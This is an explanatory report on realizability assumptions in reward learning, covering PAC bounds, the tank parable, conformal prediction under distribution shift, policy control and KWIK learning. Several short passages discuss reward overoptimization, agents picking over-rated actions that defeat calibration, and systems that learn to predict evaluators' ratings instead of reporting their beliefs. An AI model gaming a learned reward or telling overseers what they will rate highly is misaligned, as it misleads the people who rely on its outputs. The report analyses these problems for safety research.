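# Realizability assumptions in pessimistic and know-what-it-knows reward learning

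## Learning a reward from examples, and knowing when to ask

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from evidence they provide, such as outcomes labelled good or bad, demonstrations of a task, or choices between two options. The system represents what people want as a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and picks the actions that it predicts will score well. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) compared this task to recognising a cat in a video. Writing a formal test for "cat" by hand is close to impossible, but a programmer can train a recogniser on examples, and perhaps the same approach works for values.

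A system that learns a reward from examples will mostly meet situations that nobody labelled. Some methods have the system ask a person whenever the evidence leaves a case open. Others have it assume the worst among the explanations that are still plausible. Most of the theorems about both approaches assume realizability, which means that the right explanation was among the candidates from the start.

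*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot arm that learns to carry a mug of coffee across a cluttered table. It measures a few features, such as the mug's distance from a laptop, its distance from a person and how upright it stays. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w holds the unknown weights. A person demonstrating the task may guard the laptop carefully but pay little attention to how close the mug comes to someone's arm. The robot detects that the demonstrations did not settle this weight, discards its estimate, and offers pairs of movements that differ in exactly that feature. In simulation, this beat a standard question-asking method by up to 30.8 per cent when questions were few. But the robot can ask only about features on its list, and Merker and colleagues take that list as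 given.

### Hypotheses, abstention and mentors

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David (2014) introduce the basic terms with papayas in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*. A learner tastes some papayas and wants to predict from colour and softness which others will be tasty. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner can consider, which might be all the rectangles on a chart of colour against softness. Each rectangle represents the rule that papayas inside it are tasty and those outside it are not. Realizability holds if some rectangle h* makes no mistakes, so that L(h*) = 0, where L is the probability of mislabelling a papaya drawn from the supply. If the tasty papayas fall in two separate patches of the chart, no single rectangle fits and the class is misspecified, meaning it does not contain the true rule.

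Under realizability, at least one hypothesis fits every label, so the learner can safely discard any hypothesis that gets a label wrong. A short proof from the textbook shows how many examples are enough to eliminate the bad hypotheses, meaning those with an error rate above ε. Each bad hypothesis fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Summing over a finite class of |H| hypotheses, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H|e^(−εm), which is δ or less once m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε. With 1,000 hypotheses, a tolerated error of 5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of failure, 231 examples are enough. Without realizability, the same bound on bad hypotheses holds, but there is no guarantee that a good one remains.

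Theorems differ in what they assume belongs to a known class. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, distinguish the assumption that the true reward lies in a known class of rewards from the assumption that the demonstrator's policy (a rule for choosing actions) lies in a known class of policies. They prove that the reward assumption is strictly weaker when the demonstrator is optimal. For example, a mathematics question may have millions of correct written solutions, and describing what makes a solution correct requires less of the learner than describing which solution a particular student will write. In other work, the hypotheses describe the whole environment. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume both that the true environment is in the agent's class of environments and that the policy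 of the person who helps the agent is in a class of policies.

A learner can abstain by answering "I don't know", written ⊥, and it then receives the true label or a noisy observation of it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave an example in a 2016 talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs is shown a wild cat. People know from wider experience that wild cats are cats, but the classifier can't determine this from its training pictures, so it should report that the case is ambiguous.

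A different kind of help comes from a mentor, a person or a policy already known to be safe, that chooses the action when the agent asks. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the examples of a doctor who supervises AI doctors and a driver who can take over from a robotic vehicle. The mentor need not be perfect, but agents of this kind aim to do about as well as the mentor, so a poor mentor gives a weak guarantee.

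### The tank parable

One set of labels can fit more than one concept. The usual illustration is a story about tanks. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) tells a version in which the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well on so little data that the researchers became suspicious. They found that every Soviet tank in the pictures stood in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, and that the network was sorting the pictures by brightness.

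This story is a parable, and its events probably never happened. Taylor and colleagues cite a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but the passage, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), calls the story a "legend". The Dreyfus brothers tell it about woods with and without hidden tanks, with the tanks in the sun, whereas Soares puts the tanks under cloud and the empty woods in sunshine. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern, collects many more versions and tentatively traces them to a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Gwern would rather people used real cases. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give one in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on the untreated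 patients who most need the diagnosis.

Still, the parable is convenient because only four kinds of photograph matter.

| Photograph | "Soviet" if the concept is tank type | "Soviet" if the concept is brightness | In the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny | yes | yes | yes |
| American tank, cloudy | no | no | yes |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | yes | no | no |
| American tank, sunny | no | yes | no |

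Both concepts label the training set perfectly. Testing on held-out photographs does not help, since those come from the same two rows. A label for a single picture from either of the other rows would show which concept is right. Lee and colleagues built a method on this idea. They train several classifiers to agree on the labelled data and disagree on unlabelled pictures from the new setting, then request labels where the classifiers disagree most. In experiments where a misleading feature predicted every training label, four labels from the new setting helped this method more than 128 helped two methods that simply retrained on them.

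The method works because the learner could represent both concepts. If the network could represent only brightness, no hypothesis would disagree about the sunny American tank, and the learner would label it Soviet without asking. Disagreement among hypotheses is a good sign of possible error only when one of them is right, or at least wrong on different inputs from the others.

Soares applied the parable to values, using a training set in which real happy people get high ratings and real suffering gets low ones. One simple rule that fits is "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are valuable", and a capable system that followed it might build animatronic dolls. To rule this out, the designers would have needed to include a smiling doll with a low rating, which they might well never think of. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses the same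 problem as a formula, r = αq + (1 − α)s, where r is the learned reward, q is how acceptable an answer really is, and s is a feature that the preference data happened to reward, like brightness in the parable. α, between 0 and 1, measures how well r tracks q. If the connection between q and s changes after deployment, maximising r can produce answers with plenty of s and little q.

More feedback of the same sort may not help either. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a system that answers questions, some of them about facts its developers cannot observe. The system can earn full marks in training either by reporting its own beliefs or by predicting which answers the evaluators would rate as true. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce one that reports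 its beliefs, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the system, or methods that usually succeed.

### Why a low error rate was not enough

Taylor and colleagues used the name inductive ambiguity identification for the problem of detecting cases that the training data leave badly under-determined and asking the user only about those. The restriction matters because a system that asks about every case makes no mistakes but saves no work. Soares worried that a system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and ask whether happy-looking things need brains only long after the programmers had lost interest.

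The 2016 agenda set an unusually high standard for success: after a certain period, "the system makes zero significant mistakes". The goal in most learning theory is weaker. In online learning, where cases arrive one after another, the usual goal is for the average loss per round to approach that of the best available rule. A learner whose mistakes grow with the square root of the number of rounds meets this goal. It makes 1,000 mistakes in the first million rounds, an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and the rate keeps falling while the count rises without limit. That is acceptable for a spam filter, but Plaut and colleagues point out that this approach assumes mistakes are recoverable. They replace the sum of payoffs with a product. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding it in all T rounds is μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T. At 99.9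 per cent a round, the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is below one in 20,000.

Taylor and colleagues judged two existing tools against this standard and found that both fell short. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent. It needs exchangeable data, meaning that the joint distribution of the data is the same in every order, so the next case is statistically like the earlier ones. Taylor and colleagues considered this only slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one fixed distribution, and deploying a system can itself violate the assumption. For example, the Soviets may hear about the classifier and start painting their tanks to look American. Taylor and colleagues also objected that 95 per cent is too low where one error could do great harm.

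The other tool was "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008). Every answer the learner gives must be accurate, and it may abstain only a limited number of times. KWIK learning makes no assumption about the order or source of the cases, so disguised tanks are allowed. It does assume realizability, and Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient algorithms only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables. The objection to realizability, as Taylor put it in the talk, is that the actual universe will not be in the hypothesis class, because "your hypotheses need to fit in your head".

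That objection has more force against some guarantees than others. A KWIK learner that labels tanks needs only a hypothesis class that contains the right rule from pictures to labels, and that rule is much smaller than a model of the universe. The objection is stronger against an agent that plans over whole environments. Cohen and Hutter address it by allowing an enormous class, for instance every environment, including those with chance events, that a computer program could in principle simulate to any desired accuracy. They consider it innocuous to assume that a class this large contains the true environment. However, nobody can carry out the calculations for such a class, so any agent we could build would have to approximate them, and whether the guarantee would still apply is an open question.

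### Three ways for the truth to be missing

"The truth is not in the class" covers situations that call for different remedies. The division below is this report's own and does not appear in the works above.

The class may leave out the right answer even when that answer is a function of features the learner already records. Examples are tasty papayas that fall in two separate patches, and a person who minds the mug coming close only when it is tilted. The robot measures both distance and tilt, but a weighted sum of the two cannot make distance matter only when the mug is tilted. A richer class would fix this, but it would need more examples or more questions.

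Alternatively, the truth may be inexpressible because it depends on something the features do not record. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that two papayas of the same colour and softness may well taste different. The correct label is then a function g(x, u), where x is what the learner records and u is what it does not. Two cases with the same x and different u can need different labels, and no function of x alone will get both right, however rich the class. If the mug's temperature matters and the robot has no thermometer, a bigger neural network will not make up for the missing measurement. The learner can still estimate how often a papaya with a given x is tasty, and the estimate stays good as long as the distribution of u for each x stays the same. The problem can also be invisible during training. A tank classifier whose only input is average brightness would show no sign of it on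 the parable's training set, because brightness varied with tank type there.

The concept may also be unsettled in the new cases, with no fact yet about which label is right. Before mechanical ventilators, heartbeat, breathing and brain function usually stopped within minutes of one another, and doctors seldom had to decide which of them "dead" referred to. Ventilators made it possible to maintain heartbeat and breathing after brain function had stopped. This resembles the tank story, except that the people who labelled the tanks meant tank type all along, whereas earlier doctors had not chosen among the possible meanings of "dead". *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a broader version of this argument against assistance games, in which an agent tries to learn a person's unknown utility function by interacting with that person. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah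 Berlin held, there is no "true utility function" for the agent to estimate. Berlin's thesis is contested, but even without it the difficulty arises if the system has to act on a few unsettled cases.

Asking a person has a different effect in each situation. If the truth was left out of the hypothesis class, the answer is evidence that a learner with a larger class could use. If the truth is inexpressible, the person may give contradictory answers to cases that the learner can't tell apart. If the truth is unsettled, the person answering is partly deciding what the concept will mean from then on, and another person, or the same person a week later, might decide differently.

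A learner can also move from one situation to another. Its world model, which describes the environment and supplies the features its hypotheses use, may change as it learns, and hypotheses that once captured what the designers wanted rewarded may no longer express it. The questions are which guarantees still hold when the truth is missing in one of these ways, and whether a learner that starts with realizability still has it after its world model changes.

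## Guarantees that rest on exchangeable data

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without assuming that any hypothesis is true. The method, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, puts a margin of error around the output of any predictive model, good or bad. The guarantee relies on exchangeability, so in reward learning the cases a system meets in use must resemble the cases that someone labelled, and they often don't when the system picks its own cases.

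### Scores, a threshold and a prediction set

Suppose the robot arm that carries coffee has learned to predict how its owner would rate any movement on a scale from 0 to 100. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a procedure called split conformal prediction, which would turn each predicted rating into a range:

1. Fit the model f on one part of the labelled data.
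2. Take n other labelled cases as a calibration set, and give each a score for how badly its label fits the model's prediction. A common choice is the size of the error, s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold q. Here α is the error rate the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case x, output the prediction set, which contains every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q. For the robot, this is the range f(x) ± q.

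With 99 calibration movements and an error rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. If that score is 8 points and the model predicts a rating of 70, the prediction set runs from 62 to 78. If the labels are "Soviet" and "American", the set may contain one label or both, and a set with both is a natural reason to ask a person.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof, using only ranks, that the set contains the true label 95 per cent of the time. The model comes from separate data, so the scoring rule is fixed and treats the 99 calibration cases and the new one alike. If these 100 cases are exchangeable, their scores are too. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the 95 smallest,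 which has probability 95/100. For other values of n and α, the same argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

This argument doesn't require a true hypothesis. The elimination proof for papayas needed the class to contain a rule that made no mistakes, but here f can be any function. If the robot's model predicted 50 for every movement, the errors would be larger and the ranges wider, but the ranges would still contain the owner's rating 95 per cent of the time. The guarantee also holds when the model can't express the truth. A robot without a thermometer can't predict how ratings depend on the coffee's temperature, but its calibration errors already include that effect.

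However, the guarantee concerns the labels people give, and it holds only for cases like those used for calibration. If the calibration photographs came from the same collection as the training set, the tank parable's brightness classifier would have small, correct prediction sets until it was given a photograph of an American tank on a sunny day.

### Five per cent of 10,000 decisions

If the robot makes 10,000 movements, a 5 per cent error rate means about 500 of the ranges will miss the owner's rating on average. The actual number can be quite different because all 10,000 ranges use the same threshold. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the exact distribution of the number of future cases covered. With 99 calibration cases, this distribution gives roughly a 90 per cent chance of between 200 and 900 misses. A larger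 calibration set narrows this spread, but the average stays at about 500.

Setting α lower reduces the average error rate but requires more labels. As Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) note in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, with n calibration cases the threshold is infinite when α is below 1/(n + 1), so the prediction set contains every possible label. An error rate of 5 per cent therefore needs at least 19 calibration cases. To expect only one miss in 10,000 decisions, the designers would need at least 9,999 calibration cases, about as many labels as decisions. This falls far short of the goal of zero significant mistakes after a limited period of asking.

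The misses may also be concentrated in the cases where they do most harm. Marginal coverage is coverage averaged over all cases. Conditional coverage is stronger and requires the set to contain the true label 95 per cent of the time for every individual x. If 5 per cent of the robot's movements pass over a child's head, the ranges could be wrong for all of those movements and right for all the others, and marginal coverage would still be 95 per cent.

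No method can provide useful conditional coverage without further assumptions when features vary continuously, a result that *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) attributes to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. Suppose the owner rates every movement within a millimetre of some movement x₀ at zero. The calibration set almost certainly contains no movement that close, so the data look the same whether or not this is true. A method with 95 per cent conditional coverage in every possible world must therefore include zero in its range at x₀ about 95 per cent of the time, even in worlds where the owner would have given 80. The same holds for every other rating, so on average the range must fill about 95 per cent of the scale. If ratings were unbounded, the range's expected length would be infinite.

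One partial remedy is to divide the cases into groups, such as movements near people and movements away from them, and calibrate each group separately. Each group then has its own guarantee, but needs at least 19 calibration cases of its own at the 5 per cent level. Another is to assume that the distribution of labels changes smoothly with x, which can give conditional coverage in the limit of a very large sample. But this adds the kind of assumption about the world that conformal prediction was attractive for avoiding.

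### When the agent chooses the cases

Exchangeability fails when an agent searches for outcomes with a high predicted reward. Suppose the robot's model predicts within 2 points of the owner's rating for 99 movements in 100, and never predicts more than 90 for any of these. The remaining movement in each 100 brings the mug close to the laptop in a way the model misjudges, predicting 95 when the owner would give 55. A calibration set of 99 random movements will contain about one of these large errors, so the 95th smallest score will almost certainly be 2 points or less. The range has the promised coverage for a random new movement.

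Now suppose the robot generates many random movements and carries out the one with the highest predicted rating. If even one over-rated movement is among them, the robot will choose it. The range will run from 93 to 97 at the widest, far from 55.

| Movements the robot compares | Chance that it picks an over-rated one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

With 500 candidates, coverage falls below 1 per cent, although the model and threshold are unchanged. The calibration movements were drawn at random, but the new one was selected as the best of the candidates, so they are no longer exchangeable.

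Keeping an agent's behaviour statistically close to its old behaviour may not stop it from choosing over-rated options. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on how far picking the best of n candidates can move an agent from its original distribution. As n goes from 10 to 500, the bound rises only from 1.4 to 5.2, while the chance of an over-rated choice rises from 10 to 99 per cent. *Whether or Where?* (2026) recounts a similar effect in language models, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising a learned reward can improve the predicted score while the true score gets worse.

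KWIK learning works even when cases are chosen rather than randomly sampled, but only if realizability holds. Researchers who want to avoid that assumption have instead tried to adapt conformal prediction to non-exchangeable data.

### Repairs and their costs

**Weighting.** Tibshirani and colleagues consider covariate shift, in which new cases come from a different distribution but the relation between a case and its label stays the same. Let w(x) be how many times more likely x is under the new distribution than under the old one. When computing the threshold, calibration case i counts with weight

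p_i = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)),

and the new case's own share, w(x) divided by the same sum, is placed at an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. Equal weights give back the ordinary method.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2 per cent of cases without a shift and 82.2 per cent with one. Weighting with the known ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8 per cent, and weighting with an estimated ratio raised it to 91.0 per cent. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size from n to roughly (Σw)²/Σw², so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another.

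In the mug example, the robot takes the best of 500 movements, so the ratio can be worked out in advance. An over-rated movement is about 99 times more likely to be the robot's choice than a random draw, while the average weight of the others is below 0.01. If one of the 99 calibration movements is over-rated, the new movement's share of the total weight is about one half, far more than 5 per cent, so the threshold is infinite and the range includes every rating. Such a range is not very informative, but it doesn't overstate what the data support, and the robot could treat it as a reason to ask. A finite range would require about 19 over-rated movements in the calibration set, which means rating some 1,900 random movements.

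Weighting also fails if the owner's ratings of the same movements change, for instance because the concept behind them has changed. It also requires the ratio to be known or estimated. *Conditional Predictive Inference for Missing Outcomes* (2024) describes a proof that no prediction set can have both guaranteed coverage and a useful width when nothing is known about the covariate shift.

**Bounding the loss.** Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, asked how much coverage a user can lose when the data are not exchangeable. Their weights w_i, between 0 and 1, are chosen in advance, usually with more weight on recent cases. They prove that

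coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i · d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)),

where w̃_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n + 1). R(Z) is the list of errors on all the cases, and R(Zⁱ) is the same list after the new case and calibration case i trade places. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If swapping cases makes no difference, the distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns.

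This bound is useful when conditions drift slowly. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell well below its 90 per cent target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. But low weights reduce the effective sample and usually widen the prediction ranges. If every weight is zero, no coverage is lost, but the prediction set includes every possible label. With equal weights, the bound is uninformative for a robot that picks the best of 500 movements, because the distance between its choices and random movements is about 0.98, which puts the lower bound on coverage below zero.

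**Adjusting after each error.** Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about where the data come from. Their method replaces the fixed α with a working level α_t, which it updates after every case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005 in their experiments. A miss lowers α_t and so widens the next set, while a success narrows it slightly. If α_t drops below zero, the set includes everything and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates then shows that after T rounds the share of misses differs from α by at most

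(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (Tγ).

With a target and starting level of 5 per cent, the bound is 191/T. Over 10,000 decisions, the number of misses is certain to be between 309 and 691, even if an adversary picks the cases. For the first 191 decisions, the bound is at least 1, so it doesn't restrict the miss rate.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it would also hold for a procedure that output every possible label 95 per cent of the time and no label the rest of the time. It also doesn't prevent runs of errors. Suppose the robot always picks over-rated movements and never refreshes its calibration scores, which happen to include no large error. It will miss 11 times in a row before its range includes every rating, and then miss about once for every 19 ranges that include every rating. The method also needs the true label after every round, so the owner would have to keep rating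 movements for as long as the robot was in use. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock market volatility, where the true value becomes available each day without anyone having to supply it. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed threshold lost coverage for Fannie Mae's shares, while the adaptive one kept it.

### Learned rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the reward models used to train language models from human feedback. It starts from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The long answer raises the average to 9, so training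 discourages the good answer and strongly reinforces the bad one.

Pan and colleagues' reward model predicts a range for each answer's rating, and they use a held-out fifth of the training data to set the range's width for 90 per cent coverage. Answers with wide ranges have less influence during GRPO training. To test whether predictions with narrow ranges are accurate, they measured accuracy on the half of the test answers with the narrowest ranges. On three preference datasets, their model explained 54.3, 79.4 and 98.5 per cent of the variation in these answers' ratings, compared with 52.7, 77.0 and 95.5 per cent for the best of the other methods.

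These results mainly concern fixed datasets. The coverage theorem assumes that new answers are exchangeable with the calibration data, but training pushes the model towards answers that the reward model rates highly. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during training may make the ranges less reliable. They also prove a result about conditional coverage, but it requires the predicted distribution of ratings to converge to the true one, which is close to assuming realizability.

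*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates its thresholds at intervals because the model changes during training. The thresholds determine how many answers to sample for each training question, and sampling stops once the prediction set has shrunk to a single answer. At each checkpoint, the current model answers a held-out set of questions again, and its scores are used to compute new thresholds. Across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the method used 49 to 70 per cent fewer samples than ordinary GRPO at about the same accuracy.

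Recalibration was easy here because the correct answers were already known or a program could check them. With a learned reward, people would have to rate a fresh batch of answers at every checkpoint. The coverage theorem applies to one fixed version of the model, so it does not directly extend to the updates between checkpoints. Fayyazi and colleagues could also tolerate a high error rate, about 65 per cent when the model solved only two questions in five. They could do so because stopping too early only wastes a training example.

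### Policies that change their own data

A harder case is feedback covariate shift, in which the distribution of new cases depends on the data already collected. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that under ordinary covariate shift, the new distribution is fixed beforehand. An agent that learns from its calibration cases and then acts on what it learned breaks that condition. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several methods for such shifts and finds that their guarantees differ. For example, one method converges to a stable distribution but has no proof of coverage after each policy update, and another controls only the long-run average of misses.

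Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the fact that an agent may not know how the world will respond to an action but does know how likely it is to take that action. They begin with a policy π₀ that is known to be acceptably safe and a new policy π_t trained for higher reward. The agent follows a compromise between them, proportional to

min(π_t(a | x), β · π₀(a | x)),

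so a small β keeps it near the safe policy and a large one lets it follow the new policy. The obvious way to choose β is to estimate the risk at each value and take the largest that looks safe, but that favours values whose risk happens to have been underestimated. Prinster and colleagues instead raise β step by step from the safe end and stop before the first value at which the weighted estimate of risk, with a worst-case allowance for the next action, exceeds the tolerance α. They prove that the expected loss is at most α + max(α, B − α)ε, where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β depends on any single calibration case.

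In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated problem in molecular design, and the loss was the share of proposals that broke the problem's constraints. That share soon rose above 80 per cent without control but stayed near the chosen tolerance with it. Some controlled runs also found better sequences, probably because they wasted fewer attempts. Those gains came at tolerances above 60 per cent, and tolerances that high are reasonable when a failure only wastes a test but not when it injures someone. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

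The guarantee is again an average, this time over possible calibration sets. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim for a stronger guarantee, that the chosen policy's risk exceeds α with probability at most δ. They estimate the risk of every candidate policy and add a safety margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate among them. If no candidate passes, the agent falls back on a policy known to be safe. They tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and a set of safety questions for language models. In the cancer task, the target was to miss at most 4 per cent of cancers, with at most a 10 per cent chance of exceeding that limit. The method met its targets in all three tasks and had the lowest risk of the methods compared. However, the proof holds only in the limit of infinite data, and the test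 on safety questions used a fixed series of models, so the data did not feed back into the policy.

Both methods correct for changes in how the agent acts, but they assume that the situations it faces keep coming from the same distribution. This assumption is plausible for a model that answers unrelated medical questions. But a robot that moves the laptop changes the layout of the table for its next movement, and its action probabilities alone are not enough to correct for that.

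## Version spaces and know-what-it-knows learning

Unlike conformal prediction, know-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning allows the robot to move the laptop, or an opponent to pick every movement, provided that realizability holds.

The central idea is the version space, the set of hypotheses that agree with every label seen so far. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy by discarding candidate rules that conflicted with each new example. After n labelled examples, the version space is

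V = {h ∈ H : h(x_i) = y_i for i = 1, …, n}.

The region of disagreement is the set of inputs on which two members of V give different answers. For the papayas, suppose the hypotheses are rectangles with sides parallel to the chart's axes. All rectangles that fit the labels contain the smallest one that encloses the known tasty papayas, so they all classify anything inside it as tasty. They also all classify a papaya as not tasty if stretching that smallest rectangle to reach it would take in a papaya known to be bad. The rest of the chart is the region of disagreement. In the tank parable, the region consists of the two kinds of photograph missing from the training set.

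### The KWIK protocol

Li and colleagues describe KWIK learning as a series of rounds between a learner and an environment that may be hostile:

1. The learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment picks the true function h* from H.
2. In each round, the environment picks an input x, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.
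3. The learner gives an answer ŷ or abstains (⊥).
4. If it answers, ŷ must be within ε of the true value y = h*(x). A single answer outside that margin makes the whole run a failure. The learner does not see y.
5. If it abstains, it receives an observation z. This may be y itself, y plus random noise that averages zero, or a coin flip that gives 1 with probability y and 0 otherwise.

A KWIK algorithm must keep the probability of a failed run to at most δ and abstain at most B(ε, δ) times, where B is ideally bounded by a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define H.

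B does not depend on the number of rounds, so a learner with a bound of 50 asks at most 50 questions however long it runs. A successful KWIK learner also meets Taylor and colleagues' standard of no significant mistakes from the first round. But nobody can know in advance when it will ask its last question. It could see only familiar cases for a year before the one that prompts its 50th question, so somebody has to stay available to answer.

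### The enumeration algorithm

For a finite class and labels without noise, Li and colleagues give a simple algorithm:

1. Start with V = H.
2. For each input x, list the answers that the hypotheses in V give.
3. If there is only one answer on the list, give it.
4. If there are several, abstain, observe y, and remove every hypothesis with h(x) ≠ y.

The learner abstains only when at least two hypotheses in the version space V disagree. They can't both match the observed y, so each abstention removes at least one hypothesis from V. V starts with |H| hypotheses, and the learner doesn't abstain when only one remains, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

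Every answer the learner gives is correct. The true hypothesis h* is in V at the start and matches every label, so the learner never removes it. When the hypotheses in V are unanimous, their shared answer is therefore the answer h* gives. This proof uses realizability only to put h* in V at the start. The bound on the number of abstentions does not need realizability. Li and colleagues require that bound to hold even when h* is outside H, although the answers then need not be accurate.

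Their example is a bar with n regular patrons. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two are. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorised whether each group fought might have to see them all. But there are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration abstains at most 89 times.

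For some classes, the bound of |H| − 1 can't be improved. Suppose the hypotheses are 1,024 possible cut-off points on a scale. A learner that chose its own questions could halve the range each time and find the cut-off in ten questions. In the KWIK protocol, the environment chooses the questions, and it can order them so that each eliminates only one hypothesis, in which case the learner needs 1,023. Similarly, in reward learning, a robot that designs its own queries can need far fewer than one that asks only about the situations it encounters.

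### A route with unknown costs

Li and colleagues motivate the protocol with a navigation problem that is a simple case of reward learning. An agent repeatedly crosses a small network by one of three routes. Each edge has a vector x of three known features and a cost of w·x, which is the coffee robot's weighted sum with costs in place of rewards. The true weights are w = [1, 2, 0], but the agent does not know them and learns an edge's cost only by crossing it.

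| Route | Edges | True cost | Cost if w were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | four [1, 1, 1], two [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | four [1, 1, 1], one [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | four [1, 1, 1], one [0, 1, 1], one [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

The agent begins with the middle route because it has the fewest edges. It finds that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. The weights [1, 1, 1] fit both observations, and an ordinary regression might well produce them. An agent that trusted this estimate would always take the middle route and never learn that the top one is cheaper.

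A KWIK learner keeps every weight vector consistent with the costs it has observed. The edge [1, 0, 0] has cost 1, so the first weight must be 1. The edge [1, 1, 1] has cost 3, so the other two weights must add up to 2. The version space is therefore every vector of the form [1, 2 − t, t]. Every vector in this space gives the edge [0, 1, 1] a cost of (2 − t) + t = 2. The learner can also get this cost by subtraction, since [0, 1, 1] = [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0] and 3 − 1 = 2. The edge [0, 0, 0] has cost 0 under any weights. The bottom route must therefore cost 14, and the agent can reject it without trying it.

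The edge [0, 0, 1] costs t, which could still be any number. Subtraction can't determine t, because every combination of [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0] has equal second and third entries. The learner has to answer "I don't know", and the top route costs 12 + 2t.

Li and colleagues have the agent provisionally assume that an unknown edge has zero cost. The top route then appears to have the lowest cost, so the agent tries it, observes that t = 0, and now knows all three weights. Each time the agent encounters an unknown cost, it gains a feature vector that is linearly independent of those it has already seen. With d features, there can be at most d such vectors, so the agent takes a suboptimal route at most d times.

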